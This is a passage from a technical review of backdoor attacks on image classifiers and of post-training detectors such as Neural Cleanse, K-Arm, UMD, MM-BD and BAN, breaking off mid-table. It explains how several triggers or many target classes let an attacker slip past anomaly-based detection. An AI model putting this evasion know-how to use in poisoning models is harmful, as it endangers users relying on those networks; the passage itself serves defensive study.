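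Sharing a target class can also reduce the number of stamped images that a trigger needs. In the 2024 version of their study, Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on a single trigger each, using 10 to 500 stamped images. With 25 stamped images, the checkerboard alone succeeded 11.3% of the time. When ten triggers shared one target, with 25 images each, the checkerboard's average success rate over the four architectures was 96.38%, so the ResNet-18 must have scored at least 85% even if the other three networks scored 100%.

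The other nine triggers probably supplied useful examples for the checkerboard, especially the perturbed checkerboard, which had nearly the same mark and the same label. The Trojan patch also benefited. With 50 images per trigger, its success rate was 16.35% alone and 91.33% alongside the others. Less similar triggers did worse together. With 25 images per trigger, success fell from 96.33% to 82.09% for whole-image noise and from 59.61% to 23.19% for image warping. When estimating how many patches a network can hold, 25 images may therefore not be enough for a patch unlike all the others, though the checkerboard alone reached 100% with 50.

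### Several triggers on one image

Li and colleagues also combined four triggers on each poisoned image: the checkerboard, Dynamic, the photo filter and image warping. All the images had the same target class. The full combination succeeded at least 90% of the time, and the order in which they applied the triggers made little difference.

Some of the four components could activate the backdoor on their own. Early in training, the filter alone did so on 96.70% of images and warping alone on 45.81%. By the end, these rates had fallen to 52.86% and 21.37%. Noise and wave patterns, which were not in the combination, also activated the backdoor for a while but stopped doing so before training ended.

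Training does little to make a network learn every component equally. Once the network detects one component well enough to assign the target a probability near 1, the loss is close to zero, and further training hardly strengthens its response to the rest. In *A4O*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) combined several weakened triggers of different types and found that the network tended to rely on only one of them.

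Vu and colleagues addressed this by adding training images that contain only one component and keep their correct labels. A single component then no longer predicts the target class, so the network has to respond to the combination. This gives the stricter kind of N-to-one backdoor, which should activate only when all the triggers are present. They report high success rates with this method.

Both experiments gave the combined triggers a single target, so they don't show what happens when an image has two patches that lead to different classes. If one patch usually determines the predicted class, which one does so should depend on how strongly each raises the score of its own target. Testing this would require training on the patches separately and then combining them at test time.

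### Rival attackers

Independent attackers can interfere with one another, so that each succeeds less often as more join. Datta and colleagues call this "backfiring" and propose that a defender exploit it by adding artificial attackers. But the sparse pixel patterns they used as triggers were probably hard to learn anyway, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary patches.

Attackers can also be rivals in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a network on their own data and a server combines their updates. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) describes attackers who each have a different target and a uniquely shaped trigger of 24 pixels. It reports that the shared network can learn the individual backdoors without performing worse on its main task. The distinct shapes probably help, because the network can use them to separate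 the triggers.

Timing should matter as well. Attackers who contribute in every round keep supplying poisoned examples, as in simultaneous poisoning. If one attacker leaves and another joins later, this is closer to the sequential experiment, and the first trigger may weaken. Li and colleagues consider sequential attacks better suited to distributed systems but somewhat less threatening than simultaneous ones.

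A single attacker with several targets can coordinate the triggers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) do this in federated learning with *MulDoor*, which uses contrastive learning to train the network to represent images with the same trigger similarly and images with different triggers differently. They report better results than earlier attacks with several targets, which is consistent with the idea that confusion between triggers limited those attacks.

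### Three possible explanations

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for how triggers interact, but acknowledge that they still need a rigorous theory. Further experiments could test each explanation's predictions.

Their first explanation is that conspicuous triggers dominate training and overwrite fainter ones. They name the checkerboard and Dynamic as strong triggers, and the photo filter and image warping as weak ones. If strength decides the outcome, a strong trigger should survive a weak one in either order, which could be tested by repeating the experiment in reverse. The existing results already count against a simple version of this idea because, on the more likely reading of the grid, the checkerboard fell from 100% to 38.51% after training on the supposedly weak filter.

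Another possibility is that similar triggers use the same internal features, so training on one changes the response to another. Researchers could test this by disabling neurons that respond to both triggers. If the explanation is right, both backdoors should weaken, and triggers that share no neurons should not activate each other's backdoors. They could also vary the similarity of two patches and measure whether more similar patches activate each other's backdoors more often. The Trojan and Dynamic results fit this explanation best, since one trigger worked before the network had trained on it.

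The third explanation is that an overwritten trigger leaves traces in the weights, and a related trigger can restore it. The checkerboard's recovery after training on Dynamic fits this explanation, but the similarity between the triggers might produce the same result on its own. To test this, researchers could train one network on the checkerboard and let that trigger fade, then train both this network and one that was never trained on the checkerboard on Dynamic. If traces matter, the checkerboard should work better in the first network. If it works equally well in both, traces aren't needed to explain the recovery.

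## Why detectors that expect one target class fail

A user who receives a finished network doesn't know whether it has a backdoor or what the trigger would look like. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposes searching the network for a trigger. This method works well when there is one target class, and researchers who design attacks with several targets routinely test them against it.

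### Searching for a trigger in every class

Suppose a 4×4 white square makes a network classify every traffic sign as class 33. Changing 16 pixels is then enough to move any picture into class 33. Moving every picture into a class without a backdoor should take a much larger change, because the change has to outweigh what the pictures show. Neural Cleanse measures the change needed for each class and looks for a class that needs an unusually small one.

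A candidate trigger has two parts. The mask m gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1, and the pattern Δ gives it a colour. Adding the trigger to an image x means computing, for each pixel,

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern's pixel. Values in between let the search change the mask gradually.

For each class t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

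ℓ(t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images x. Here f is the network, and ℓ is the usual classification loss with t as the desired label. The size of the pattern, |m|, is the sum of all the mask values (the L1 norm), so a pattern that fully replaces 16 pixels has size 16. The search is much like ordinary training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the algorithm adjusts the trigger. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images still ended up in class t.

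*Neural Cleanse* runs a separate search for each class. Its released code takes about ten minutes to search all 43 classes of a traffic-sign network. Searching a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours. Wang, Yao and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only those for the 100 most promising classes, plus another 100 chosen at random for comparison. This shorter search found the same target class, but a shortlist of 100 can't include every target if there are several hundred.

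### The anomaly index

The search produces one pattern size per class, and the next step is to decide whether any is suspiciously small. A fixed limit wouldn't work for every task, because the size needed to reach a clean class depends on the pictures and on how different the classes are. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the pattern sizes of the classes within one network.

It takes the median of the K sizes and the distance of each size from that median. The median of these distances is called the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Then

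anomaly index of class t = |size of t − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 expresses the index in standard deviations. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, and multiplying it by 1/0.6745 ≈ 1.4826 gives one standard deviation. Neural Cleanse reports a class as a target if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median. It ignores unusually large patterns because they suggest a class that is hard to reach.

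The example output published with the *Neural Cleanse* code is for a backdoored traffic-sign network. The median size is 64.47 and the spread, which already includes the factor 1.4826, is 13.24. The pattern for class 33 has size 16.12, so its index is

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65.

In this network, the detector would report any class with a pattern smaller than about 38 pixels. It reported only class 33.

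Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, each with one target class. The highest index was above 3 in all six and below 2 in the matching clean networks. The detector found the right target class every time, but it also reported 23 clean classes in the network for 1,283 faces. More classes give more opportunities for false alarms. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of the 1,282 clean classes would fall more than two standard deviations below the median. But the clean version of this network produced no false alarms, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation.

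### Three premises

Wang, Yao and colleagues express the reasoning behind the detector as an inequality. Write |T| for the size of the attacker's trigger, and δ_t for the size of the smallest pattern that moves images of every class into class t. If t is the target class, then

δ_t ≤ |T| ≪ δ_i for every other class i.

The argument has three premises:

1. A small pattern is enough to reach a target class.
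2. The same pattern works on images from every source class.
3. Few classes are targets, so their small patterns stand out.

An all-to-one backdoor with a small patch satisfies all three premises. A large patch can violate the small-pattern premise even with one target class. On traffic sign images 32 pixels wide, the detector began to miss square patches wider than 14 pixels. The largest patch it could detect covered 18% of the image on handwritten digits and 39% in the network that recognizes 1,283 faces, where clean classes needed larger patterns.

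When a backdoor has a separate trigger for each target class, each patch still moves pictures from any class into that patch's target. Such a backdoor violates only the premise that few classes are targets, and only if the attacker chooses many targets. An all-to-all backdoor violates that premise because every class is a target. It also violates the premise that a trigger moves pictures from any class into the target, because its patch moves pictures from only one source class into each target.

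Wang, Yao and colleagues explicitly assume that most classes are not targets. They argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden is unlikely to risk detection by putting many backdoors into one network. But extra targets are harder for their detector to find, because each one makes the others less unusual. Schneider and colleagues later showed that even 1,000 targets need not reduce clean accuracy.

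### How targets hide one another

In an invented network with ten classes, one class is a target with a pattern of size 16, and the other nine have patterns of sizes 60, 62, 64 and so on up to 76. The median size is 67, and the distances from it, in order, are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7, 9 and 51. The median distance is 5, which gives a scaled spread of 5 × 1.4826 = 7.41. The target's index is 51 / 7.41 = 6.9, far above the threshold.

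Now suppose that six classes are targets, each with its own patch. The patterns for these classes have sizes from 14 to 19, and those for the four clean classes have sizes 66, 68, 70 and 72. The median is 18.5, which is within the targets' range, and the scaled spread is 5.93. The smallest pattern therefore has an index of 4.5 / 5.93 = 0.76, too low to be flagged. The four clean classes have indexes between about 8 and 9, but the detector flags only unusually small patterns, so it classifies the network as clean.

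The table adds some cases in between and one in which every class is a target.

| Targets | Pattern sizes of targets | Pattern sizes of clean classes | Median | Scaled spread | Index of smallest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 60, 62, … 76 | 67 | 7.41 | 6.88 |
| 4 | 15 to 18 | 62, 64, … 72 | 63 | 11.86 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 15 to 19 | 64, 66, … 72 | 41.5 | 37.07 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 14 to 19 | 66, 68, 70, 72 | 18.5 | 5.93 | 0.76 |
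| 10 | 14 to 23 | none | 18.5 | 3.71 | 1.21 |

Detection fails when targets make up half of the classes. The definition of the anomaly index implies a limit of this kind. At least half of the classes always lie within one median absolute deviation (MAD) of the median, so their index is at most 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. Neural Cleanse can therefore never report more than half of the classes as targets, whatever the sizes of the reconstructed triggers.

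A detector could also flag unusually large patterns, which would reveal the backdoor in the network with six targets. This wouldn't help when every class is a target, because then no pattern is unusually large or small.

### Tests with several patches and targets

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this weakness themselves by giving networks a growing number of target classes, each with its own trigger in a different colour pattern. The table shows roughly how many targets a network could have before detection failed.

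| Task | Classes | Most targets detected | Share of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |

An attacker therefore needs more than a few targets to defeat the detector. In the YouTube Face network, average attack success dropped noticeably once more than 15.6% of the classes were targets, so some of the 375 triggers probably worked poorly. In the other three networks, the attacker could give every class a trigger without reducing clean accuracy.

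All four limits are below one half, unlike in the invented example. Real pattern sizes vary more, and extra targets weaken the index in two ways. Their patterns are the smallest, so the median size moves down towards them. Their sizes are also the farthest from the median, which increases the median distance (the MAD).

The published traffic-sign output allows a rough estimate of the combined effect. If the clean sizes are normally distributed with a mean of 64.47 and a standard deviation of 13.24, and every target has the same size as class 33, the index would be about 3.5 with one target and 2.5 with eight. It would fall to the threshold of 2 at about eleven targets. The measured limit of eight is somewhat lower but of the same order.

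When many triggers each have their own target class, the index's comparison between classes fails, but the search for triggers still works. In the traffic-sign networks with many targets, Wang, Yao and colleagues recovered the correct trigger for every target class, and all of these patterns were smaller than those of the clean classes. A cautious user could look at the patterns and notice that many are small, solid blocks of colour.

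Several triggers for one target class are much easier to detect. Wang, Yao and colleagues put nine white squares in different places on traffic signs, all with the same target. The search only has to find one small pattern that leads to that class, so the class still stands out from the other 42. But each run recovers only one of the squares, and they had to repeat detection and repair three times before every square had a success rate below 5%.

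### When the patch works from only some classes

All-to-all backdoors cause problems earlier, during the search. Under the next-class rule on CIFAR-10, for example, the attacker's patch makes the network classify cats as deer, but dogs as frogs and frogs as horses. A pattern that moves 99% of all images to "deer" would also have to work on the eight other classes that the patch sends elsewhere. The patch is therefore little help, and the search should end with a pattern about as large as it would find in a clean network.

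This differs from the failure with one trigger per target, where all the patterns may be small. A user who looks at the sizes themselves, and not only at the differences between them, might notice ten small patterns but would see nothing unusual in ten patterns of ordinary size.

In their study of all-to-X backdoors, Wang, Tian and colleagues measured the pattern sizes in CIFAR-10 networks with a white-square trigger and different numbers of targets. With one target class, that class had clearly the smallest pattern, and Neural Cleanse identified it as the target. With two, five, eight or ten targets, the sizes were similar across all classes, so Neural Cleanse wrongly classified the networks as clean.

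The number of targets alone can't explain why the all-to-X backdoor with two targets is hard to detect. Two targets out of ten are still a minority, and Neural Cleanse could detect three out of ten on handwritten digits when each had its own patch. In the all-to-X backdoor, however, a single patch sends one group of source classes to the first target and the rest to the second, so the search for either target has to overcome the patch's effect on the other group.

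But detection with two targets doesn't always fail. Wang, Tian and colleagues also used Neural Cleanse to repair networks and measured how often the attack still worked. At a poisoning rate of 0.6%, with the usual random assignment of classes to two targets, the attack's success rate after repair averaged 30.3%, with a standard deviation of 29.9 points over five runs. The repair seems to have worked in some runs and failed in others. With five, eight or ten targets, the average was between 68% and 74%. The results were less regular at lower poisoning rates.

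A possible remedy is to search for a trigger separately for each pair of source and target classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggested this for triggers that work on only some source classes, and tested it successfully on a digit network with one backdoored pair. They did not test it on an all-to-all backdoor, which has K backdoored pairs.

Those pairs would still be a small minority. A network with K classes has K(K − 1) pairs, so the backdoored share is 1/(K − 1), or 11% for ten classes and 2.4% for 43. Searching by pairs could therefore make two premises hold again, because each pattern has to work from only one source class and most pairs are clean. It wouldn't help if every class had its own trigger, because each trigger works from every source class, so all pairs are backdoored.

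Searching every pair of source and target classes has two difficulties. Even without a backdoor, a small pattern may be enough to make a network mistake one class for a similar one, such as cats for dogs, so backdoored pairs stand out less. The search also takes a long time. The network for 1,283 faces has about 1.6 million pairs, which would take about 278 days on one graphics card if each search took 14.6 seconds, as it did for a whole class. Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed a divide-and-conquer search that would multiply the original computing time by log K instead of K, where K is the number of classes, but left its evaluation to later work. Some later detectors use other statistics to deal with many source and target pairs.

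### Other detectors have the same trouble

Other detectors besides Neural Cleanse also do worse with several targets. Li and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, MMBD, UMD and RNP-U on networks with ten triggers. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUROC is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing.

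All four detectors did well when the ten triggers shared one target class. AUROC was nearly 50% lower under the next-class rule and about 40% lower with random targets. Li and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage points. If they are, detection under the next-class rule was little or no better than guessing. RNP-U, which makes the network unlearn its ordinary task before looking for a backdoor, did best throughout. UMD also did worse with several targets, even though its developers designed it for such backdoors.

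The shared-target result shows that having ten triggers does not by itself defeat a detector. As with the nine white squares, the detector needs to find only one easy way to reach the target class. If each trigger's target were instead drawn independently at random from ten classes, the ten triggers would have about 6.5 different targets on average. More than half of the classes would then usually be targets, which the anomaly index cannot handle.

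Li and colleagues also plotted the Neural Cleanse pattern sizes for a ResNet-18. Under both the next-class rule and random targets, the sizes varied irregularly across classes and didn't indicate which classes were targets. This may be partly because most of the ten triggers change the whole picture instead of a small patch, so some targets may have had no small pattern for the search to find.

None of the four detectors correctly named the target classes in these two cases. Under the next-class rule, every class is a target, so a complete answer must list all ten. Neural Cleanse can't do this because it never reports more than half of the classes. The failure to name the targets is therefore less informative than the fall in AUROC, which measures only how well a detector tells whether a network has a backdoor.

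### Detecting the backdoor, naming its targets and recovering its trigger

A detector may correctly report that a network has a backdoor but name the wrong target classes, or name the right class without recovering the attacker's trigger. Papers that report only whether the anomaly index exceeded 2 don't distinguish these outcomes, but a user who wants to repair the network needs to know more than whether it has a backdoor.

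Xue and colleagues report Neural Cleanse's results on a network with ten Tiny-ImageNet classes and their N-to-N backdoor, which targeted classes 0, 1 and 2. Neural Cleanse correctly detected a backdoor but identified the targets as classes 0, 2 and 7, missing class 1 and wrongly flagging class 7, which was clean. The patterns it found for classes 0 and 2 looked nothing like the real triggers.

Even the two correct classes may be due to chance, since three classes picked at random from the ten would include at least two of the targets about 18% of the time.

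Neural Cleanse probably misses the attacks of Xue and colleagues mainly because of their triggers, not the number of target classes. The triggers make faint changes across a colour channel, which violates the premise that a trigger is a small pattern, so a search for a small mask is poorly suited to finding them. Neural Cleanse also missed their N-to-One attack, which has a single target class, on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the highest index for that attack was 0.81, lower than the 1.32 of a clean network. The version with three targets reached 1.65, also below the threshold.

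The same problem affects the evidence from Hou and colleagues, whose triggers are pictures hidden across the whole image. In their tests with several target classes, the average anomaly index stayed below 2. They attribute this to the triggers, which change each image differently and so leave no fixed pattern for the search to recover. For visible patches, the tests by Wang, Yao and colleagues with separate colour patterns are better evidence of how many targets the detector can handle.

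Recovering the trigger can also fail in the simplest case, with one patch and one target. The method searches for the smallest pattern that works, which may not be the one the attacker used. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared the recovered and original triggers in their six networks. The table also gives the overlap between the neurons that respond most strongly to each pattern, from 0 (no neurons in common) to 1 (the same neurons).

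| Network | Size of attacker's trigger | Size of recovered pattern | Overlap in neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 | 0.89 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.79 | 0.58 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.11 | 0.78 |
| Trojan, square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.10 |
| Trojan, watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.12 |

In the first four networks, the trigger was a plain white square, and the recovered pattern appeared in the same place with roughly the same shape. The last two networks come from an attack that designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. Their recovered patterns were in a different place from the trigger, were about a tenth to a sixth of its size, and activated mostly different neurons. These patterns still led to the right target class, so the detector identified the target without finding the trigger. A repair based on the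 recovered pattern may then leave the original trigger working.

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that in larger models, Neural Cleanse often detected the backdoor but failed to recover the exact trigger. In smaller models, it often missed the backdoor, but when it found one, it recovered the trigger accurately.

They also found that the search can produce a highly effective pattern for a class with no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, one pattern resembled an aeroplane, and adding it to other pictures made the network classify them as aeroplanes. Networks without a backdoor also have weaknesses of this kind, called universal adversarial perturbations. If these patterns are small, they can cause false alarms or make a real target class stand out less, even when the network has only one target class.

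## Detectors that allow for many target classes

Later detectors drop at least one of the three assumptions behind Neural Cleanse. K-Arm and UMD search for a trigger between each pair of classes, so a trigger only needs to work on images from one source class. Other methods replace the comparison of trigger sizes with a different measurement, but some still assume a single target class.

### Searching every pair of classes

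Searching every ordered pair of source and target classes takes 90 searches for ten classes, 1,806 for 43 classes of traffic signs, and 999,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, reduce computation by leaving most trigger searches unfinished. Their method, K-Arm, is based on the problem of a gambler who must keep choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each machine corresponds to a trigger search. There is one search for each pair of source and target classes, plus one for each target class in case a trigger works from every source, or K² in total for K classes.

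K-Arm starts by running every search for two rounds. A round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that still works on at least 99% of the images, or when it runs out of time. After those two rounds, K-Arm continues only one search per round. It usually picks the search with the best score, which depends on how small the trigger is and how fast it has been shrinking. In 30% of rounds it picks at random, so a search with a poor early score can still be continued. In one backdoored network, the target class's trigger remained larger than many others until the fifth round, so a shortlist made at the beginning would have missed it.

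Two rounds of a million searches would still take too long, so K-Arm first screens the pairs using clean images. Stamped training images keep most of their original content, so a backdoored network also learns a weak link between the ordinary features of the source class and the target. K-Arm keeps a pair only if the target's score ranks in the top quarter for at least 90% of the clean images from the source class. In tests on ImageNet networks, some of which had one backdoored pair, screening cut the average time from about 24 hours to 33 minutes. The link may be weaker in an all-to-all backdoor, where each pair has fewer stamped examples.

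Searching by pairs of classes also turns up natural patterns, the small changes that make even a clean network confuse similar classes. To distinguish these from planted triggers, Shen and colleagues search in both directions. If two classes are similar, a small pattern should be enough to make the network mistake either one for the other, whereas a planted trigger usually works in only one direction. On networks from three rounds of TrojAI, a US government competition for backdoor detectors, this check raised K-Arm's accuracy from 75–80% to 89–91%.

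Under this check, a backdoor that uses the next-class rule does not look like a natural pattern, because its patch turns cats into deer but deer into dogs. If a label rule swaps two classes, the same patch works in both directions and does look like a natural pattern. K-Arm can still find the backdoor if at least one other pair of classes is not part of a swap.

In its final step, K-Arm compares the smallest trigger with a fixed size limit instead of with the triggers of other classes, so having several target classes doesn't mask the backdoor. But the right limit depends on the task, and choosing it well requires some networks that the defender already knows to be clean or backdoored.

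### Testing whether one pair's trigger works for another

*UMD* describes a way to tell planted triggers from natural patterns without such networks. An all-to-all backdoor has many backdoored class pairs but only one patch. If the search for the pair cat → deer recovers something close to that patch, the same pattern should also make the classifier label dogs as frogs and ships as trucks. A natural pattern that makes it label cats as dogs would not be expected to cause either of these errors.

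For each pair a of a source class s and a target class t, UMD first searches for the smallest trigger δ_a that makes the network classify at least 90% of the clean images of class s as t. Neural Cleanse requires 99%, which could rule out the attacker's own patch, because an all-to-all backdoor's success rate seldom exceeds the network's clean accuracy. UMD runs the whole procedure once for patches and once for faint changes to the entire image, and reports a backdoor if either run finds one.

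Next, it measures how well each trigger transfers to every other pair:

T(a → b) = share of images from b's source class that δ_a moves into b's target class.

With ten classes, this gives 90 × 89 = 8,010 values. UMD needs no further searches to compute them, because it only applies the 90 existing triggers to clean images. Its developers prove that if the attack and the search both work perfectly, the trigger of a backdoored pair transfers at least as well to another backdoored pair as to a clean one.

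UMD then looks for a set A of pairs whose triggers work for one another but not for pairs outside the set. It tries to maximise

H(A) is the lowest average transferability between one pair in A and the others in A, counting both directions, minus the highest average transferability from A to any one pair outside A.

The set can contain only one pair per source class, because a single patch can't reliably send one class to two targets. In an invented example, transferability is 0.9 between any two of ten backdoored pairs and 0.1 from these to any clean pair. The set of all ten scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A set with only five of them scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because the triggers work just as well for the five backdoored pairs left out. The subtracted term therefore favours including every backdoored pair, so the defender doesn't need to know how many there are.

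Checking every possible set of pairs would take too long, so UMD starts with two pairs that have high transferability, adds the best remaining pair at each step, and keeps the set with the highest H. It repeats this from five starting points.

This procedure produces a set even for a clean network, so UMD needs a final test. Write z_a for the size of the trigger found for pair a. The test computes

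r = (median of 1/z_a inside A − median of 1/z_a outside A) / (1.4826 × MAD of 1/z_a outside A).

Taking reciprocals turns unusually small triggers into unusually large values. Only pairs outside A determine the normal size and spread, so the suspected pairs can't make one another look normal, as they do in Neural Cleanse. Using the median inside A also keeps one small natural pattern from causing a false alarm.

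The threshold for r depends on the number N of pairs outside A. More pairs make it likelier that one will have an extreme value by chance. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is

θ = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/N)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If A contains one pair per source class, the threshold is about 3.22 for ten classes (N = 80) and 4.02 for 43 classes (N = 1,763). Neural Cleanse always uses 2.

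### How well the pair searches work

The table shows the percentage of backdoored networks that each method detected in *UMD*'s experiments. The all-to-all backdoors used random one-to-one assignments of source classes to target classes.

| Dataset | Backdoor | UMD | K-Arm | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-one | 90 | 100 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-all | 95 | 45 | 30 |
| GTSRB | All-to-one | 95 | 100 | 85 |
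| GTSRB | All-to-all | 100 | 75 | 35 |
| Imagenette | All-to-one | 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Imagenette | All-to-all | 100 | 80 | 15 |

Most rows cover 20 networks, half with a patch and half with a faint X-shaped pattern over the whole image. The patch attack mostly failed in the last row's setting, so that row covers only ten networks, all with the X-shaped pattern, and is not evidence about patches.

K-Arm did worse on all-to-all backdoors, even though UMD's developers chose K-Arm's size limit using the known answers. Its requirement that a patch succeed on 99% of images may be part of the reason. On CIFAR-10, the all-to-all patches succeeded on an average of 91.4% of images, so the attacker's real patch would not usually have met that requirement.

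UMD raised false alarms on four of 30 clean networks, or 13%, compared with the intended 5%. The procedure runs for two kinds of trigger, so it has two chances to raise an alarm, which could explain much of the excess. A version that ignored transferability and looked for unusually small triggers among all the pairs flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 networks. Searching by pairs therefore also requires some way to exclude natural patterns.

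A user who wants to repair a network also needs to know which class pairs have a backdoor. In the all-to-all networks it detected, UMD identified 98% of the backdoored pairs on CIFAR-10, 86% on GTSRB and 65% on Imagenette. Its developers attribute the low Imagenette figure to natural patterns. UMD also identified fewer pairs when the backdoor was weaker. With 1,500 poisoned images instead of 3,000 on CIFAR-10, it still detected every all-to-all network but found only 70% of the pairs.

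UMD's developers adapted it to backdoors with one trigger per target by making it select several sets of pairs in turn. In ten CIFAR-10 networks with three patches each, it found 28 of the 30 triggers and wrongly reported two sets of clean pairs. Only three of the ten classes were targets in this test. If every class had its own patch, there would be no clean pairs for estimating the normal trigger size. UMD also did worse with several targets in Li and colleagues' ten-trigger tests.

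The number of pairs also makes UMD impractical for large label sets. UMD took 4.3 hours to check an Imagenette network with ten classes, or about 172 seconds per pair. At that rate, the 999,000 pairs in a network with 1,000 classes would take more than five years on one graphics card, and the transferability table would have nearly a trillion entries. The developers suggest speeding up the searches with K-Arm's warm-up rounds.

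### Measuring margins instead of triggers

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, avoid searching for a trigger at all. Their detector looks for an image that the network assigns to a class as decisively as possible. Write g_c(x) for the score that the network gives class c on image x, before it converts scores to probabilities. The statistic for class c is the maximum margin,

r_c = the largest value, over all possible images x, of g_c(x) − (the highest score of any other class).

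The method starts from 30 images of random pixels, changes each one step by step to increase the margin, and keeps the highest margin it finds. It needs no clean images and makes no assumption about the trigger's shape or size.

A backdoor is expected to raise the target class's score and lower the others because all the stamped images contain the same pattern, whereas ordinary pictures of a class vary a great deal. Training can therefore make the network respond very strongly to that pattern.

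A linear classifier shows why the margin should be large. Let a trigger v move images from class s to class t, and let the classifier label both clean and stamped images with a margin of at least τ. Then

g_s(x) − g_t(x) ≥ τ and g_t(x + v) − g_s(x + v) ≥ τ.

If the scores are purely linear, g(x + v) = g(x) + g(v). Adding the two inequalities gives g_t(v) − g_s(v) ≥ 2τ, so the trigger alone scores higher for the target class than for the source class by at least twice the ordinary margin.

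This argument fails for an all-to-all backdoor, because adding a fixed amount to each class's score can't make the model change every class to the next one. A real network isn't linear and might still have unusually large margins, but the derivation gives no reason to expect them.

MM-BD's final test also assumes one target. It sets aside the largest margin, fits a probability distribution to the other K − 1, and checks whether the largest is unusually large under that distribution. With ten classes and a 5% false-alarm rate, the largest margin must exceed about the 99.4th percentile. If several classes are targets, the fit includes all but one of their large margins, which can make the largest look less unusual. Neural Cleanse has the same weakness, although it compares trigger sizes instead of margins.

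MM-BD allows for any number of source classes, because it doesn't need a pattern that works on pictures from all of them. On CIFAR-10, Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested it on backdoors with the patch from *BadNets* and one target class. It detected all 30 networks in which every other class was a source and 27 of 30 in which only one was. It also flagged four of 30 clean networks. Li and colleagues obtained poor results for MM-BD with several target classes, which fits the assumption in its final test.

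### Two classes or several attacks

Comparing classes also fails when there are only two. The two pattern sizes are then equally far from their median, so neither is an outlier, however small it is, and Neural Cleanse can never detect a backdoor.

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) addresses both this case and networks that contain several attacks. Its statistic, expected transferability, measures how well a trigger reconstructed for one image works on others, whereas UMD measures transfer between pairs of classes. A planted trigger should work on many images, but a change that makes a clean network misclassify one image is often specific to that image.

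The same threshold reportedly works across datasets, attack configurations and search algorithms. With several target classes, this matters more than the choice of statistic, because a detector with a fixed threshold can test each class without using the others as a baseline for what is normal. Additional targets therefore don't make the first one harder to detect. The method needs neither the training set nor clean reference networks.

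An all-to-all backdoor has only one patch, so it may not count as "several attacks". *UMD: Unsupervised Model Detection for X2X Backdoor Attacks*, whose authors include the 2022 paper's first author, states that no known earlier unsupervised method deals effectively with arbitrary combinations of source and target classes.

### Separating backdoor features from ordinary ones

BTI-DBF, a method from 2024, doesn't search for each target class in turn. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, describe how it works and propose a competing method. BTI-DBF takes the features that the network computes just before its final layer and learns a mask m that divides them into two groups. The features inside the mask should be enough to give a clean image its correct label, while those outside should lead to a wrong one. Write L(m) for the classification loss when the final layer uses only the features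 inside the mask, and L(1 − m) for the loss when it uses only the rest. The method minimises

L(m) − L(1 − m).

It then trains a generator to alter images so that the ordinary features change little and the suspected backdoor features change a lot. The procedure doesn't specify a target class, so it doesn't assume that there is only one.

Xu and colleagues found a weakness in the first step of BTI-DBF. The simplest way to reduce the first loss is to put almost every feature inside the mask, which leaves nothing useful outside it. In their tests on CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF detected only five of 20 networks backdoored with an ordinary patch trigger. When they added a penalty on the size of the mask, it detected 18. Both results are for backdoors with one target class, and both were reported by the developers of a rival method.

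BAN uses the same penalised mask but also disturbs the network. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, chosen to make the network misclassify as many clean images as possible. The resulting errors should spread over many classes in a clean network, but in a backdoored one the disturbance tends to activate the neurons that respond to the trigger, so the errors collect in the target class. BAN strengthens this effect by passing only the features outside the mask to the final layer. It reports a backdoor if the errors are concentrated enough in one class.

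For an all-to-all backdoor, Xu and colleagues propose examining the errors separately for each source class. Under the disturbance, images of cats should mostly be classified as deer, and images of deer as dogs. This approach doesn't assume a single target, but it may make clean networks harder to recognise because they also make predictable mistakes, such as confusing cats with dogs. Their errors may therefore be concentrated within each class even if they are spread out overall.

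Xu and colleagues tested BAN's detection only on single-target attacks, so the results don't show whether it can detect backdoors with many target classes. Across three network designs on CIFAR-10, BAN classified 97.2% of networks correctly, including 59 of the 60 with a patch trigger and all 60 clean ones. They used all-to-all backdoors only to test repair, and those had generated or whole-image triggers instead of patches.

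### Clean images and computing time

The table gives the requirements and running times of the methods that check a finished network. The times come from different graphics cards, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Clean images | Reference networks | Time per network |
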